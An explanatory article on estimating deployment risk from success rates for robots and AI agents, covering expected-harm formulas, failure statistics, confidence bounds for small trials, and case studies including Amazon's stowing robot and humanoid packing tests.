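# From Success Rates to Deployment Risk for Robots, Driverless Cars and Long-Running AI Agents

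## From a success rate to expected harm

A success rate is the share of a machine's attempts that meet a stated criterion under stated conditions. An attempt is one try at a defined unit of work, such as a robot arm's grasp at a cup, a walking robot's step, or a database call by an AI agent (a program that carries out computer tasks by itself). Researchers report success rates for nearly every robot and agent because they are easy to measure and compare. But anyone deciding whether to let the machine into a kitchen or onto a street needs to know its expected harm, which is the average loss over a period, in money, injuries or deaths.

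Expected harm depends on more than the success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the usual measure of AI agents, the mean success rate, does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. Ando similarly argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that benchmarks show that a robot is competent at a task, but a factory or a hospital also needs to know how often a person must step in to stop, reset or rescue it (an intervention), and what happens when the site or the software changes.

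### The formula

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

**expected harm per period = N × p × h × S**

N is the number of attempts in the period. It measures exposure, the amount of activity over which failures are counted, which can also be measured in hours or miles. The failure probability p is one minus the success rate. The harmful fraction h is the share of failures that cause damage or injury, rather than having no effect or being caught or repaired in time. Severity, S, is the mean loss per harmful failure.

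A hypothetical household robot tidies up, fetches things and loads the dishwasher. It makes 500 manipulations a day and 99.9% of them succeed, so it fails once every two days on average, or about 182 times a year. Most of these failures are harmless, such as a dropped towel. If one failure in 1,000 injures someone, a single robot causes an injury about once every five and a half years, and many families would own one for years and think it perfectly safe. But 10,000 of these robots would cause about 1,800 injuries a year, or five a day.

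To bring that down to 18 a year, the designers must cut the product of p and h by a factor of 100. They could raise the success rate to 99.999%, make failures less dangerous so that only one in 100,000 hurts anybody, or cut both p and h by a factor of ten. All three reduce expected harm by the same amount, but they are very different engineering projects, and only the first and third would raise the success rate.

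Each kind of failure gets its own row in the calculation, with its own p, h and S, and the expected harm is the sum of the rows. If an injury costs $2,000 on average (also an invented figure), injuries cost $365 per robot per year. A second row covers dropped dishes. If one attempt in 20,000 breaks a $30 dish, each robot breaks about nine dishes a year, at a cost of $274. Broken dishes cost about three-quarters as much as injuries because they happen fifty times as often. Some people will not want to add dishes to injuries, in which case the rows need separate totals.

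This way of thinking comes from the analysis of industrial accidents. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor accidents had objected that no such list can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add a last row for all other scenarios and estimate its probability like that of any other row, using the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

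Of the four numbers, h and S are the hardest to find in a robotics paper, and they depend heavily on the places, objects, people and situations in which the machine works. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) estimates only these two for household robots. It assumes that a failure will happen and does not estimate p. For each part of the robot (its body, the object it carries, the contents of that object) and each person or thing nearby, it multiplies the probability of a harmful contact after a failure by the severity of that contact, then adds up the products. Hot coffee gets a higher severity than iced water. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway can hold it on the side away from a passer-by. This makes a drop less likely to scald anyone, though the robot is no less likely to drop the bottle.

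Failures differ in their consequences even when nobody is at risk, but a success rate counts them all the same. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) logged every attempt by a small robot arm, which they built themselves, to move a cube from a table to a tray and back. Of its 19 failures at placing the cube in the tray, 11 ended sooner than a typical success, usually with the cube lying beside the tray. Another seven lasted almost until the 48-second limit.

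### When the more successful robot does more harm

Because h can vary far more than p, ranking machines by success rate can put the more harmful one first. Here are two invented household robots, each in a fleet of 10,000. Robot A is quick and confident. Robot B moves slowly and gives up when it is unsure, so in nearly all of its failures it leaves an object where it was.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
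|---|---|---|
| Attempts per robot per day | 500 | 500 |
| Success rate | 99.9% | 99% |
| Failures per robot per year | about 182 | 1,825 |
| Harmful fraction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Injuries per year, whole fleet | about 1,800 | about 180 |

Robot B fails ten times as often as Robot A but injures a tenth as many people. It leaves five jobs undone every day, so it is more annoying to own. A buyer who sees only the success rates will choose Robot A.

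A similar but faint pattern appears in real tests. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models controlling a simulated robot arm on 92 tasks with built-in hazards, such as a laptop standing between a cup and its coaster, and ran every task three times. Without added safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 79% of its 276 runs safely and successfully, compared with 75% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But it also did harm more often, in 11.2% of runs compared with 9.1%. In the formula's terms, 53% of GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful runs were harmful, compared with 36% of Gemini 4 Argon's.

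The difference in harm is 31 runs against 25, which could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence about which model is safer. "Harm" here also includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Because the tasks all test safety, the fractions of harmful runs don't measure how often either model would hurt someone in an ordinary kitchen.

### Attempts, hours and miles

Laboratories tend to report failures per attempt, while safety engineers work per hour and traffic statisticians per mile. The probability of failure per attempt times the number of attempts per hour gives the failure rate per hour. If the household robot does its 500 manipulations in a ten-hour day, it makes 50 an hour, fails 0.05 times an hour, and injures someone 0.00005 times an hour, or once in 20,000 hours. Similarly, a rate per mile times the average speed gives a rate per hour. A hypothetical car that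 has two crashes per million miles and averages 25 miles an hour also crashes once in 20,000 hours.

The same calculation works on real logs. In three of Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, the robot arm made 47 attempts in 30.9 minutes and failed at 10 of them. That is a 21% chance of failure per attempt at 91 attempts an hour, or about 19 failures an hour.

Whether failures are measured per attempt or per hour can change which robot looks more reliable. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts and makes 60 attempts an hour averages 0.06 failures an hour. A slower one that fails once in 500 attempts and makes 20 an hour averages 0.04. The faster robot will fail less often over a fixed list of chores, but the slower one will fail less often if the owner leaves it running all day. Ando's proposal for forecasting interventions accounts for this by modeling them as counts, with operating exposure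 as an offset, a term that makes the expected count proportional to operating time.

A rate also differs from the probability that something happens within a given time. A rate can exceed one and grows in proportion to time; a probability stops at one. The lecture notes *Rates & Probabilities* give both conversions. For a rate r and a time t, the probability of at least one event is

**P = 1 − e^(−rt)**

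and in the other direction r = −ln(1 − P) / t. The household robot fails 0.5 times a day on average, yet the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 39%, because some days have two or three. Over three days the chance is 78%. Simply adding the daily chances would give 118%, which is impossible. For small numbers the difference vanishes, and people can treat an injury rate of 0.00005 an hour as a probability without trouble. Both formulas assume that the rate stays constant. They break down for a robot whose gripper wears out, or whose owner brings home a puppy.

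### How many failures to expect

An average of one failure every two days leaves open how the failures spread over the days. When many attempts each have a small and independent chance of failing, the number of failures follows, very nearly, the Poisson distribution. Write λ for the average number, N × p. The probability of exactly k failures is then

**e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!**

For the household robot, λ is 0.5 failures a day. The robot has no failures on 61% of days, one on 30%, two on 8%, and three or more on a little over 1%. The approximation gives 60.65% for a day without failures, and the exact value, 0.999^500, is 60.64%. The approximation still holds if each attempt has its own failure probability. The error in any probability it gives for the number of failures is at most the sum of the squares of the attempts' failure probabilities, which is 0.0005 for this robot.

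The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, λ. The 10,000 robots are expected to cause 1,825 injuries a year, so the actual number should be within about 85 of that figure in 19 years out of 20. They cause an average of five injuries a day, with none on about two or three days a year and 15 or more on about one day every twelve years.

The same formula explains how a failure can stay hidden until a product is in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that developers test language models on datasets many orders of magnitude smaller than the traffic in deployment, and tries to forecast behaviour across 100,000 queries from an evaluation of 1,000. A failure with a one in 100,000 chance per query has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries and a 63% chance of appearing over 100,000 queries.

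### What correlation changes

All of the Poisson figures assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of another. Real failures often share a cause, and these correlated failures occur together more often than independent ones would. When one cause disables several components or machines, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

When losses simply add up, their expected total is the sum of the expected losses, even if they are correlated. Suppose that half of the fleet's injuries now come from a software fault that occurs on one day in a hundred and injures 250 people each time. The other half occur independently, at an average of 2.5 a day. The fleet still averages five injuries a day, or 1,825 a year. But a day with 15 or more injuries, which used to come once in twelve years, now comes about every hundred days. A company that watches its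 robots for 90 days has a 40% chance of never seeing the fault, and it would then estimate the injury rate at half its true value.

Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance if their products match. They define risk as a whole curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Expected harm is the mean of that curve, and two fleets with the same mean can have very different curves. The same problem arises when Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of AI agents. Their score is one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach, where a medium breach counts 0.5 and a grave one counts 1. An agent with medium breaches in 4% of tasks and one with grave breaches in 2% both score 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues leave this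 score out of their overall reliability average, because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

Correlation matters most for backups, where harm requires two things to fail at once. Suppose a robot's controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 movements, and a protective stop, a separate mechanism that halts the arm, also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen at once in one of every million movements. If one in ten of their failures comes from a shared cause, such as a voltage drop, both happen at once in about one of every 10,000 movements, which is a hundred times as often, even though each part is as reliable as before. The same problem arises when a second sensor fails in the same fog as the first.

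The average also rises when simultaneous failures make each other worse. Say a delivery service has one technician, who needs ten minutes to rescue a stalled robot. If ten robots stall on ten different days, they lose 100 minutes in total. If all ten stall at once, the first waits 10 minutes and the last waits 100, for a total of 550. The number of failures is the same, but S is higher because the severity of each failure depends on how many others happen at the same time. Occasionally, simultaneous failures do less harm than separate ones would, for example when two robots hit the same vase, which can break only once.

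Finally, correlation between trials reduces how much information a test provides. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. In the industrial robot benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), for example, each job in a run starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind, so treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. Suppose a test has 50 runs of 20 jobs each. If outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 jobs provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. If all the jobs in a run succeed or fail together, the 1,000 jobs provide the same information as 50 independent ones.

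Few people have checked how strongly robot failures cluster in practice, and the question is still open. Telrandhe and Sharma did check, and found no sign of streaks. Their arm succeeded in 8 of the 13 attempts at placing the cube that came straight after a failed one, and in 28 of 47 placement attempts overall, which is nearly the same rate. But 13 attempts are too few to settle much. They are compatible with a true success rate after a failure of anywhere from about 36% to 82%, and even that range assumes the 13 attempts were independent.

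## What a small laboratory test of a robot arm can show

Thirteen attempts is about normal for a robotics experiment. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands that learn their skills, 89 of which include a test on a real robot. In 19 of those 89, the researchers don't report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 papers that give a count for each task or condition, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. Trial counts are similar in research on simpler grippers. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviews 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none of the 13 papers gives a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the results.

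### How a trial works

A person sets out the objects, starts the robot, waits until it finishes or runs out of time, and decides whether it succeeded. Then the person puts everything back, which roboticists call a reset, and starts again.

The criterion for success varies a lot between papers. In one grasping paper in Abuelsamen's survey, the robot must hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. In another, which used simulation, the robot must hold the object for half a second. One group scored the same attempts under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate changed by nearly 20 percentage points.

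A robot's measured success rate also depends on the time limit. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI LBM Team, 2025, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*) had robots turn a mug the right way up, both in simulation and on a real table. The real robots succeeded more often, although simulation is usually easier. The simulator stopped every run at a fixed time, while a human operator decided when to end each real run. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real runs, the success rate dropped to a similarly low level.

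Arkhangelskiy therefore proposes reporting a curve, F(t), the probability that the robot has finished the job within t seconds. A success rate with a 30-second limit is one point on this curve, F(30). Some attempts never succeed because the robot has dropped the object out of reach or triggered a safety stop, so the curve levels off below 1. The gap between that level and 1 is the rate of these hard failures. The gap is more useful than F(30) for estimating harm, because a robot that needs 35 seconds and a robot that throws the scissors on the floor both count as failures at 30 seconds.

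### What twenty successes in a row establish

A robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 may be perfect, but one that fails once in 20 attempts on average would also get that result 36% of the time.

If the trials are independent and the failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

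If a robot arm completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability at about 3/n. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* calculates the exact bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

This bound is one-sided because it limits only how low the robot's true success rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between its lower and upper bounds. With 2.5% in place of 5%, the lower bound on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials is 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%.

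The same reasoning works when some trials fail. For k failures in n trials, the exact binomial bound (also called the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

**Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. One failure in 20 trials gives an upper bound of 21.6% on the true failure rate. For nine successes in ten trials, the two-sided interval for the true success rate is 55.5% to 99.7%.

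Many researchers use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives the margins for ten trials as about 30 percentage points at 50% success and 19 at 90%, and recommends at least 100 trials per task. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 9 successes in 10 trials, it gives an upper limit of 109%, and for 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a margin of zero.

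Demonstrating a high success rate takes many trials. The table shows how many a robot must complete without failure to support a given success rate at 95% one-sided confidence. The last column assumes about 850 trials a day, the pace *Physical AI* gives for AutoEval, a test station that resets and scores its own trials.

| Success rate to support | Trials without a failure | Time at 850 trials a day |
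|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 8 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3.5 days |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 35 days |

Showing a 99.9% success rate takes 2,995 trials if the robot never fails, and about 4,740 if it fails once. A robot whose true success rate is exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even a robot that succeeds 99.99% of the time would do so only about three times in four, so a company needs a robot much better than the 99.9% standard to be likely to pass.

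All this concerns only p. The hypothetical household robot injures someone once in a million attempts. The rule of three applies to injuries as well as failures, so a tester would need three million attempts without an injury to show that the injury rate is no higher than that. One robot making 500 attempts a day would need 16 years, while a fleet of 10,000 would need less than a day. A laboratory with one arm can't measure injury rates this low by waiting for injuries.

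### Trials that share a setup

The bounds assume that the trials are independent. Suppose one camera mounting in ten is slightly crooked, which makes the robot miss half its grasps. A laboratory that mounts the camera once and runs 3,000 trials has a 90% chance of never seeing the problem. Remounting the camera every 100 trials gives 30 mountings and reduces that chance to 4%. The number of mountings matters far more than the number of trials. After 30 good mountings in a row, the upper bound on the share of crooked mountings is 9.5%. An operator can also hide a problem, for example by always turning the mug's handle toward the gripper without noticing.

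When the dependence is milder, the equivalent number of independent trials comes from the same formula that reduced the 1,000 factory jobs to 208:

**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here m is the number of trials in each session and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same session. Even if ρ is 0.05, 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100 give about as much information as 504 independent trials.

In Arkhangelskiy's tests, a robot arm moves many objects from one bin to another in each episode. The moves within an episode share a starting arrangement and lighting, so he computes his confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes instead of single moves. This method needs a reasonable number of episodes, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that corrections for dependence can be unreliable when there are only a few runs.

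Conditions can also drift during a test. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a post by Humanoid, which builds humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, describes a training run in which the robot's average score, essentially its success rate, rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. But in about 10% of episodes the robot still ran the old software, and its score in those episodes rose just as much. The task had become easier, and the training had achieved nothing. Without those comparison episodes, the rise would have looked to the company like an impressive improvement from training.

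### The Toyota study

The TRI LBM Team designed its experiment to address these problems. It tested whether a large behavior model, a single network trained on demonstrations of many tasks, learns a task better than a network trained on that task alone. The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each combination of task, condition and policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) generally got 50 real or 200 simulated trials. The real tasks ranged from turning over a mug to coring an apple, slicing it, and wiping the knife.

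The evaluator tested every policy once from each starting arrangement, in random order, before going on to the next, so that a change in the afternoon light would affect all the policies about equally. To reset the scene, the evaluator matched the live camera picture to an overlaid image of the desired arrangement. Evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing, so they couldn't favor one, even unconsciously.

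They scored each trial by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, some of them from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases. That rate is low enough for comparing policies that succeed about half the time, but too high for testing whether a policy succeeds 99.9% of the time. If scorers made mistakes at that rate, they would record about 69 failures in 2,995 flawless trials. AutoEval has the same problem because it starts using its automatic scorers once they exceed 95% accuracy.

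For each policy, the researchers calculated a probability distribution over its true success rate, assuming at the start that all rates were equally likely. To compare two policies, they used a sequential test, which checks after each pair of trials whether the difference is clear and keeps the chance of wrongly declaring a difference below 5%. They tightened the threshold when comparing more than two policies on a task.

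Across all tasks, large behavior models given extra training on each task clearly beat the single-task networks, and matched them with only a third to a fifth as much task-specific data. The results for individual tasks were much less clear. On five difficult real tasks that were new to the large models, 50 trials per policy showed a clear difference in success rate on only two. Comparing completed milestones, such as coring an apple, showed a clear difference on four. The single-task policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, but by the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

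Most robotics experiments are smaller than this, and the TRI LBM Team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise." *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials per policy. Abuelsamen notes that with 20 trials per policy, even a 20-point gap is not statistically distinguishable. Better designs need fewer trials. He estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap. He also cites a study in which scoring partial progress established a difference in 18 trials, where scoring only success or failure would have taken 80.

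The Toyota study also has weaknesses. Its intervals apply only to the particular networks the researchers trained, and training the same network again could produce a better or worse one. After the evaluations, the team found an error in how it had scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials was impractical, but a smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions.

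The main limitation for estimating harm is that the researchers deliberately made the tasks hard. They aimed for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and note that they could easily have raised or lowered the rates by changing the starting arrangements. So the study is good evidence about which training method works better, but a buyer can't use its success rates to estimate how often the robot would fail in a kitchen, even if the setting stays the same.

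### An hour without routine resets

A robot at work has to continue from whatever state its last actions left behind. In *Habilis-β*, Kang, Park, An and colleagues (2026) tested this with a humanoid robot that packed goods for an hour. In each cycle it took one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor belt. The researchers counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time or an operator had to stop it. They shuffled the objects after five interventions in a row, and refilled the bins only when the bins were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row.

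The researchers report the success rate, the number of tasks completed per hour, and the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. Any two of these should determine the third. The robot completed 124 tasks in an hour with a success rate of 82.7%, so it made about 150 attempts and failed 26 times. An hour divided by 26 is 138 seconds, close to the reported 137.4. Dividing the average length of an attempt, 24 seconds, by the failure probability, 0.173, gives about the same result.

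The table repeats this for π0.5, a publicly available model, with two kinds of training data, and for Habilis-β in simulation.

| One-hour runs | Tasks per hour | Success rate | Implied failures | Implied seconds between interventions | Reported seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β, real robot | 124 | 82.7% | 26 | 138 | 137.4 |
| π0.5, better data, real robot | 79 | 67.5% | 38 | 95 | 94.6 |
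| π0.5, standard data, real robot | 19 | 19.6% | 78 | 46 | 46.1 |
| Habilis-β, simulation | 572.6 | 78.5% | 157 | 23 | 39.2 |

The real runs fit, but the simulated one is far off because of how the results were averaged. Each row for the real robot describes one task. The simulated results cover three tasks, each run for an hour with three different random seeds. Kang and colleagues calculated each measure for each run, then averaged across the runs.

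Averaging the times between interventions across tasks makes a robot look more reliable than it is. If it needs help every 20 seconds on one task and every 60 seconds on another, the average is 40 seconds. But in an hour on each task it needs help 180 + 60 = 240 times, or once every 30 seconds. The average success rate has a similar problem, because it gives a slow task with few attempts as much weight as a fast one with many.

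The simulated results for another model, GR00T N1.5, show the effect almost in isolation. With standard training data it succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, so nearly every attempt ran to the time limit, which was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 for the third. The average of those limits is 20 seconds, close to the reported figure of 20.4. But three one-hour runs made up entirely of timeouts would contain 240 + 240 + 120 = 600 interventions, or one every 18 seconds. The total count is therefore the better basis for working out how many people must stand by to help the robots.

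The simulated runs also show that a robot can succeed more often and yet need help more often. Kang and colleagues sped up Habilis-β by compressing the slow, unimportant movements in its training demonstrations. The success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, and the number of completed tasks more than doubled. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the faster robot made more attempts and had more chances to fail.

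The real robot failed in 26 of 150 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 12% to 24% if the attempts were independent. They probably weren't, because the robot kept picking from the same two piles, and the test was a single one-hour run. The advantage over π0.5 with standard data is so large that these limitations hardly affect the comparison. Still, at the measured rate, the better robot would need help about 210 times in an eight-hour shift. Operators intervened both when the robot was merely too slow and when they had to stop it in an emergency, so the number of interventions is a better measure of how much attention the robot needs than of how much damage it does.

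### From 78% to 99%

Humanoid reports a much higher success rate for its robot, which lifts a tote, a large plastic crate, off a table with both arms. After about four days of reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error, its success rate rose from 77.6% to 98.9%, and its output from 122 to 279 totes an hour.

Humanoid describes this as a roughly twentyfold drop in failures, which is right per attempt. Failures per hour fell less, by roughly elevenfold, because the robot now works faster. It used to fail 35 times in about 157 attempts an hour, and now it fails three times in about 282. At the company's target of a 99.9% success rate and the same speed, it would fail about once every three and a half hours.

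The text of the post doesn't give the number of evaluation trials behind these percentages, so they can't be used to calculate a bound. If 98.9% is simply successes divided by trials, there must have been at least 87 trials. One failure in 87 trials would give an upper bound of 5.3% on the failure probability, while 11 failures in 1,000 would give 1.8%. The number of trials is also missing for another of the company's tasks, moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor. Even after training, the robot missed a third of its grasps there, but it recovered by itself every time, and Humanoid saw no interventions in its evaluations. That is encouraging, because it means that most of those misses only slowed the robot down. But the rule of three can't give a bound without the number of cycles, which could be 30 or 3,000.

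Humanoid also argues that it has "line of sight" to its target. Its simulated robots now routinely reach 100% success, and the real robot's learning curve has so far followed the simulated one. This is reason for optimism about further training, but success rates in simulation can differ greatly from those on a real robot. Abuelsamen cites one policy that, on the same task, succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on a real arm.

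At 282 attempts an hour, a direct test of the tote-lifting robot would take under 11 hours to reach the 2,995 attempts needed to support a 99.9% success rate, if the robot didn't fail once. Supporting 99.99% would take about four and a half days, slightly longer than the robot spent in training.

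## Which failures of Amazon's stowing robots do damage

Laboratory tests rarely produce enough failures to sort by consequence, but a warehouse robot can fail hundreds of times a day. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts goods on shelves, which the company calls stowing. The robot had completed more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse, and human observers classified the outcomes of its latest 100,000 attempts. It succeeded in 86% of them. About two-thirds of the failures only wasted time, and fewer than one in 50 damaged anything.

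### Packing a fabric pod

Amazon keeps much of its stock in pods, four-sided fabric bookcases that small mobile robots carry around the building. Amazon says each compartment is about a foot square and holds up to ten items. Elastic bands across the front stop items from falling out while the pod moves. People stow items in these pods by hand more than 14 billion times a year. Stowing is hard for a robot because the compartments are crowded, the bands get in the way, and a single warehouse can hold more than a million different products.

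A worker takes items out of plastic totes, removes any that are already damaged or unsuitable for the robot, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One worker supplies three robots, each with a wall of 32 slots where items wait for a suitable pod. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it, and software estimates how much room each compartment has, or could have if the robot pushed the contents together. The software then chooses an item, a compartment and a way to insert the item.

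A separate machine pulls the bands aside with a hook. The main arm grips the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, which feed the item into the compartment while the paddles stay outside. If the compartment already has a gap, the robot inserts the item upright or lays it flat. If not, it does a sweep, sliding a thin aluminum plank into the compartment, usually between the wall and the nearest item, and pushing everything to one side.

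### How the robot keeps hold of an item

During a stow the robot works mainly by touch. Sensors on its tool measure force and torque along six axes, which lets it back off before it presses too hard, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. Vulcan is Amazon's name for both this robot and another that picks items out of the pods. After a sweep, the software compares the width of the new gap with that of the item in the gripper. If the gap is too small, the robot doesn't try to insert the item.

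The robot also checks for problems during the insertion. The paddles press inward as the belts push the item out, so the paddles should close once the item has left. If they stay about as far apart as the item is wide, the item is still between them, perhaps because it has hit the compartment wall. A stalled belt is another warning sign. In either case, the robot runs the belts backward to pull the item back into its grip, then returns it to the waiting slots for another try.

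Hudson and colleagues call this an unproductive cycle. The checks reduce h, the fraction of failures that do harm, by turning a possible drop into a delay. They protect merchandise and are separate from the certified protective stops that protect people. They also let the robot attempt tight fits that would otherwise be too risky, so it fails as often as it does partly because most failures do little harm.

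Drops generally have the same causes as harmless failures, such as too little space, but in a drop the robot doesn't detect the problem and carries on. Soft and thin items are the hardest for the robot to sense. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the compartment, bent downward and slid along the edge to the floor. With items 2 mm thick or less, the paddles flex too much for the robot to detect whether the item has left them.

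### What happened in 100,000 attempts

The last column of the table converts the counts to an hourly rate.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share of all failures | Per hour, at 224 stows an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85,859 | | 224 |
| Unproductive, item kept in the gripper | 9,311 | 65.8% | 24 |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3,767 | 26.6% | 9.8 |
| Other defect | 819 | 5.8% | 2.1 |
| Damage | 244 | 1.7% | 0.6 |

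In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 stows an hour. At a success rate of 85.86%, that takes about 261 attempts. Since 0.24% of attempts damage an item, one robot would damage about 0.6 items an hour. Over a 20-hour day, it would damage about 13 items and drop nearly 200.

The hourly figures are estimates because the speed and the outcome counts come from different samples. They can be checked against the cycle times that Hudson and colleagues report for the 100,000 attempts, which add up to 336 hours. Changing pods, which takes about six seconds for every eight items stowed, adds another 18 hours. At that pace, the robot makes about 282 attempts an hour and damages 0.7 items, which is close to the first estimate.

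With 244 cases of damage, chance would move the count by only about 31 either way if the attempts were independent. Mistakes by the observers could matter more. If they wrongly recorded damage in one attempt in 1,000, that would account for 100 of the 244 cases. They could also miss a cracked item inside an intact box. The "Other" category is also loose, and includes items that stick out of a compartment and bands that haven't closed properly, either of which may cause an item to drop later, when the pod is moving.

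Which kind of failure costs the most depends on how severe each kind is, but Hudson and colleagues give no figures for severity. If picking up a dropped item cost $1 of a worker's time and a damaged item cost $15, drops and damage would each cost a little under $10 an hour, although drops are 15 times as common. Unproductive cycles also cost money, since they take up about 15% of the robot's stowing time.

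Hudson and colleagues want to cut unproductive cycles from 9% of attempts to about 3%. If they did that and changed nothing else, the success rate would rise from 86% to 92%, but the robot would damage and drop as many items per attempt as before.

### Inserting and sweeping

Sweeping goes wrong much more often than inserting or stacking an item in an existing gap. For this comparison, h counts any defect as harmful, including drops that break nothing.

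| | Insert or stack | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 79,795 | 20,204 |
| Failure probability, p | 9.3% | 33.3% |
| Share of failures that are defects, h | 39% | 29% |
| Defects per 100 attempts, p × h | 3.60 | 9.68 |
| Defects per 100 items stowed | 4.0 | 14.5 |

A sweep is 3.6 times as likely to fail, but its failures are less likely to be defects, probably because many sweeps fail before the robot lets go of the item, when the plank doesn't fit or the gap is too small. Sweeps cause 2.7 times as many defects per attempt. The ratio rises to 3.7 per item stowed because a third of sweeps stow nothing.

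The overall defect rate therefore depends on how often the robot uses each method. Sweeps made up 20% of attempts. If they made up 40%, and each method's defect rate stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 4.8% to 6.0% of attempts, and from 56 to 74 defects per 1,000 items stowed. With no sweeps, it would fall to 40 per 1,000. Defects could easily increase as a warehouse fills up before Christmas, even if the robot gets no worse at either method. The same calculation isn't possible for damage alone, because Hudson and colleagues break down only total defects by method.

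### A planner that counts only success and time

Avoiding sweeps would also waste time, because pods would be sent away sooner and emptier. The planning software has to balance these drawbacks. The version in everyday use ranks the methods by past success rate. It plans direct inserts first, putting the largest item into the smallest gap that will fit it, and then plans sweeps.

A newer version uses machine learning to predict, for each combination of item, compartment and method, the probability of success q and the time the attempt will take if it succeeds (t₁) or fails (t₀). With n items stowed in time T so far, the expected stowing rate after the attempt is:

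**q × (n + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − q) × n / (T + t₀)**

The planner looks for the combination that raises this rate the most. When T is much longer than one attempt, this nearly amounts to maximizing q − r × t, where r is the current rate, n/T, and t is the expected length of the attempt. At 224 stows an hour, each second of an attempt subtracts 0.06 of an item from that value. If the pods are nearly full and the rate has dropped, each second subtracts less, so the planner accepts riskier attempts.

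The formula distinguishes failures only by how long they take, which can favor the harmful ones. Among direct inserts and stacks, a harmless failure took 18.24 seconds on average, but a failure with a defect took only 10.17, presumably because the robot had no item to retrieve. Suppose two possible inserts each succeed 90% of the time and take 10.87 seconds when they do. The first, whose failures are all harmless, takes 11.6 seconds on average, while the second, whose failures are all defects, takes 10.8. A planner with accurate predictions would choose the second, although it drops or damages something one time in ten.

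Fixed constraints rule out some dangerous choices, such as putting heavy items high in a pod. A more general solution would be to penalize each predicted drop or damaged item. The model would then have to predict each kind of failure separately, which is harder for damage because there are few examples to learn from.

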